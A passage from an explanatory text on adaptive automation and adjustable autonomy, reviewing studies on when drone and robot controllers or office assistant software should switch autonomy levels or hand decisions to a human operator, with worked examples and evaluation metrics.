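A vehicle or its control station can also add automation when the operator starts to struggle. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this with 16 people, who each completed 12 simulated five-minute missions. Participants identified targets in a drone's video, rerouted a ground vehicle when it met an obstacle, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever they noticed an icon move on the map.

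The automation recognised the drone's targets for the participants. It did not change how the vehicles were driven, so it raised the level of autonomy for only one function. In the manual condition, participants never had this help. In the static condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software checked at the halfway point how many of the first four icon movements the participant had noticed, and turned the help on only if they had noticed fewer than half.

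| Average result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both produced better results than manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation also led to significantly better detection and lower workload than static automation, but the difference on the awareness questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues report a 54% improvement in detection from static to adaptive automation, but the improvement calculated from their averages is about 35%.

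The paper attributes the adaptive condition's advantage over the static one to giving help only to people who need it. That is hard to reconcile with the help staying off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions (four for each of the 16 participants). In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Even if detection in those four missions had gone from 0% to 100%, the overall average would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, less than half of the observed 15-point difference. Chance or some unrecorded difference between the conditions must explain the rest. The study is therefore good evidence that target recognition helped, but weak evidence that adapting it to the operator did.

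Four icon movements are also too few to judge one person reliably. Someone who notices 40% of movements on average has about a 52% chance of noticing at least two of the four, and would then get no help. A longer check would reduce such errors but delay the help.

The study didn't test having the help on from the start. If the help benefits nearly everyone, leaving it on might be the best rule, and a controller would have little to adjust. The software also never turned the help off once it had started, so the experiment couldn't test a threshold for turning it off.

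Measuring an operator's performance is harder outside a simulator. Taylor points out that the software can't detect a mistake without data on the true state of the world. Designers often get around this by adding a second task with known answers, but that task also takes attention. Measurements of the brain, heart or eyes don't need an extra task, but the software has to average them over time, which delays its response.

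Taylor's own experiment shows that adaptation can do harm. Participants controlled a simulated unmanned ground vehicle and looked for threats, with help from either automated driving or a beep that supported their visual search. Performance fell when either aid was adjusted to the difficulty of the task, while workload rose with the adjusted driving and fell with the adjusted beep. The controller responded to the task's demands rather than the operator's performance, so the result doesn't directly contradict Parasuraman and colleagues, but it is a reason to test each automated function separately.

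### Testing whether the timing matters

A vehicle that changes its own level may do better than one at a fixed level just because it spends some time at each level. To find out whether the timing of the switches matters, a tester can use what psychologists call a yoked control, recording the switch times in one run and imposing them on another run where events come at different times. Both runs then have the same number of switches, the same alerts and the same time at each level, but the switches respond to events only in the original run.

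Suppose the search robot takes 315 seconds with waypoint travel throughout, 305 seconds with a switching schedule borrowed from another run, and 290 seconds when it times its own switches. Of the 25 seconds saved, 10 come from using a mixture of levels and 15 from the timing. The borrowed schedule could also be slower than a fixed level, because it might leave the robot in autonomous search on the rubble.

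For a controller that monitors the operator, the comparison schedule should come from a different person. Help then arrives when that person was struggling, so the comparison shows whether responding to the current operator matters. Participants should not know whose schedule they are getting, since they might ignore alerts they believe are random.

The static condition in the 2009 study resembles a yoked control, but it can't test timing because both kinds of automation came on halfway through the mission. The Birmingham maze would also have needed changes, because its noise was in the same place on every trip, so one trip's schedule would have fitted another fairly well. Such a comparison is safer in a simulator, since a badly timed switch could make a real robot fall down stairs.

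### Weighing a handover against the wait

Handing over to a person is useful only if the person responds soon enough. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) develops a rule for this from software assistants that rescheduled meetings and did other office tasks for a research group. An early version referred decisions to its user and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act alone after five minutes without an answer, which led one assistant to cancel the group's weekly research meeting by mistake.

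Their solution takes account of how good each party's decision is likely to be, when the person is likely to answer and how much the delay costs. If the person keeps control until they answer, the expected value of asking is:

expected value = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely the person is to answer at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of their decision, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of waiting until then. The software should compare this with the value of deciding by itself immediately, and with plans that ask first and take control back later. It should include taking control back in its plan if, at some moment:

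expected further cost of waiting > quality of the person's decision − quality of the software's decision

The same reasoning can apply to the search robot. Suppose it stops at the edge of the rubble and asks its operator to take the joystick. The handover would save 112 seconds compared with continuing autonomously, minus the time spent waiting for the operator. The operator answers after 10 seconds in 90% of cases, but is away for five minutes in the other 10%.

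The average wait is 39 seconds, so asking is worthwhile. If 10 seconds pass without an answer, the operator must be away, and the remaining 290 seconds of waiting would outweigh any benefit of the handover, so the robot should continue by itself.

| Rule | Average loss compared with an immediate handover |
|---|---|
| Continue without asking | 112 s |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 39 s |
| Ask, then continue after 10 seconds without an answer | 21 s |

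A time limit on the operator's reply doesn't always help. If the operator is equally likely to answer in each second, however long the robot has already waited, and each second of delay does the same harm, the expected further wait never changes. Scerri and colleagues show that the software should then leave control with the person indefinitely, provided it was right to ask. Taking control back makes sense when each further second does more harm than the last, or when silence suggests that nobody is there.

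The software can also put off a decision while it waits for a person. An office assistant program could postpone a meeting until it got an answer, but one postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else. The search robot could explore a nearby corridor until its operator was free. By contrast, a robot in *MOSAIC* (2026) suspends its mission while it waits for a measurement location. A tester could score both whether the robot needed to ask and how much useful work it lost while waiting.

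These decisions depend on estimates that may be wrong. Scerri and colleagues' users took an average of five minutes to answer at a desk but an hour on a handheld device, so no single time limit would have suited both. A trial should include legs in which the operator is slow or absent, and compare actual response times with the software's estimates. Scerri and colleagues report that their final system made consistently sensible decisions over several months, but it was handling office meetings, which provide little evidence about how it would work on a moving vehicle.

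### Measuring the vehicle's self-assessment

A vehicle needs a reasonable estimate of what it can do by itself in order to hand over control at the right time. Norton and colleagues call this proficiency self-assessment, and their metrics can test it separately from the switching rule. One metric is the correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its performance. A search robot that is equally uncertain about smooth floors and deep rubble has no good basis for choosing when to hand over control, whatever threshold it uses.

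Another metric plots the robot's success rate on the tasks it attempts against the share of tasks it hands over. Suppose the robot can cross 80 of 100 patches of rubble by itself. If it hands over the 20 patches where it is least confident and crosses 76 of the other 80, its success rate rises from 80% to 95%. Handing over 20 patches at random would leave the rate at about 80%, so the rise shows that the robot can recognise most of the patches it would fail to cross.

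A reward that penalises failure can combine these results into one score. If a successful crossing earns 1 point, a failure loses 4 and a handover scores 0, the robot should attempt a crossing only when its chance of success is above 80%. The penalty should reflect the mission, since getting stuck in rubble may delay the search by a few minutes while falling down a stairwell may end it.

Forecasting time is the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure. If operators need ten seconds to take the joystick, a correct prediction five seconds ahead comes too late for a handover, though the robot could still stop. A tester should compare forecasting time with the operators' measured response times, and also count false predictions, because a robot that constantly predicted failure would always warn early enough.

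Norton and colleagues distinguish between the robot's estimate of its chances, how it communicates that estimate, and what the operator understands. The robot might correctly calculate a 40% chance of crossing the rubble but show only an amber light, which the operator takes to mean that it will probably succeed. A tester could check for this misunderstanding by asking the operator to estimate the robot's chances before each crossing. Norton and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet thoroughly validated some of these metrics in experiments, so a tester should check in pilot runs that better scores coincide with better-timed handovers.
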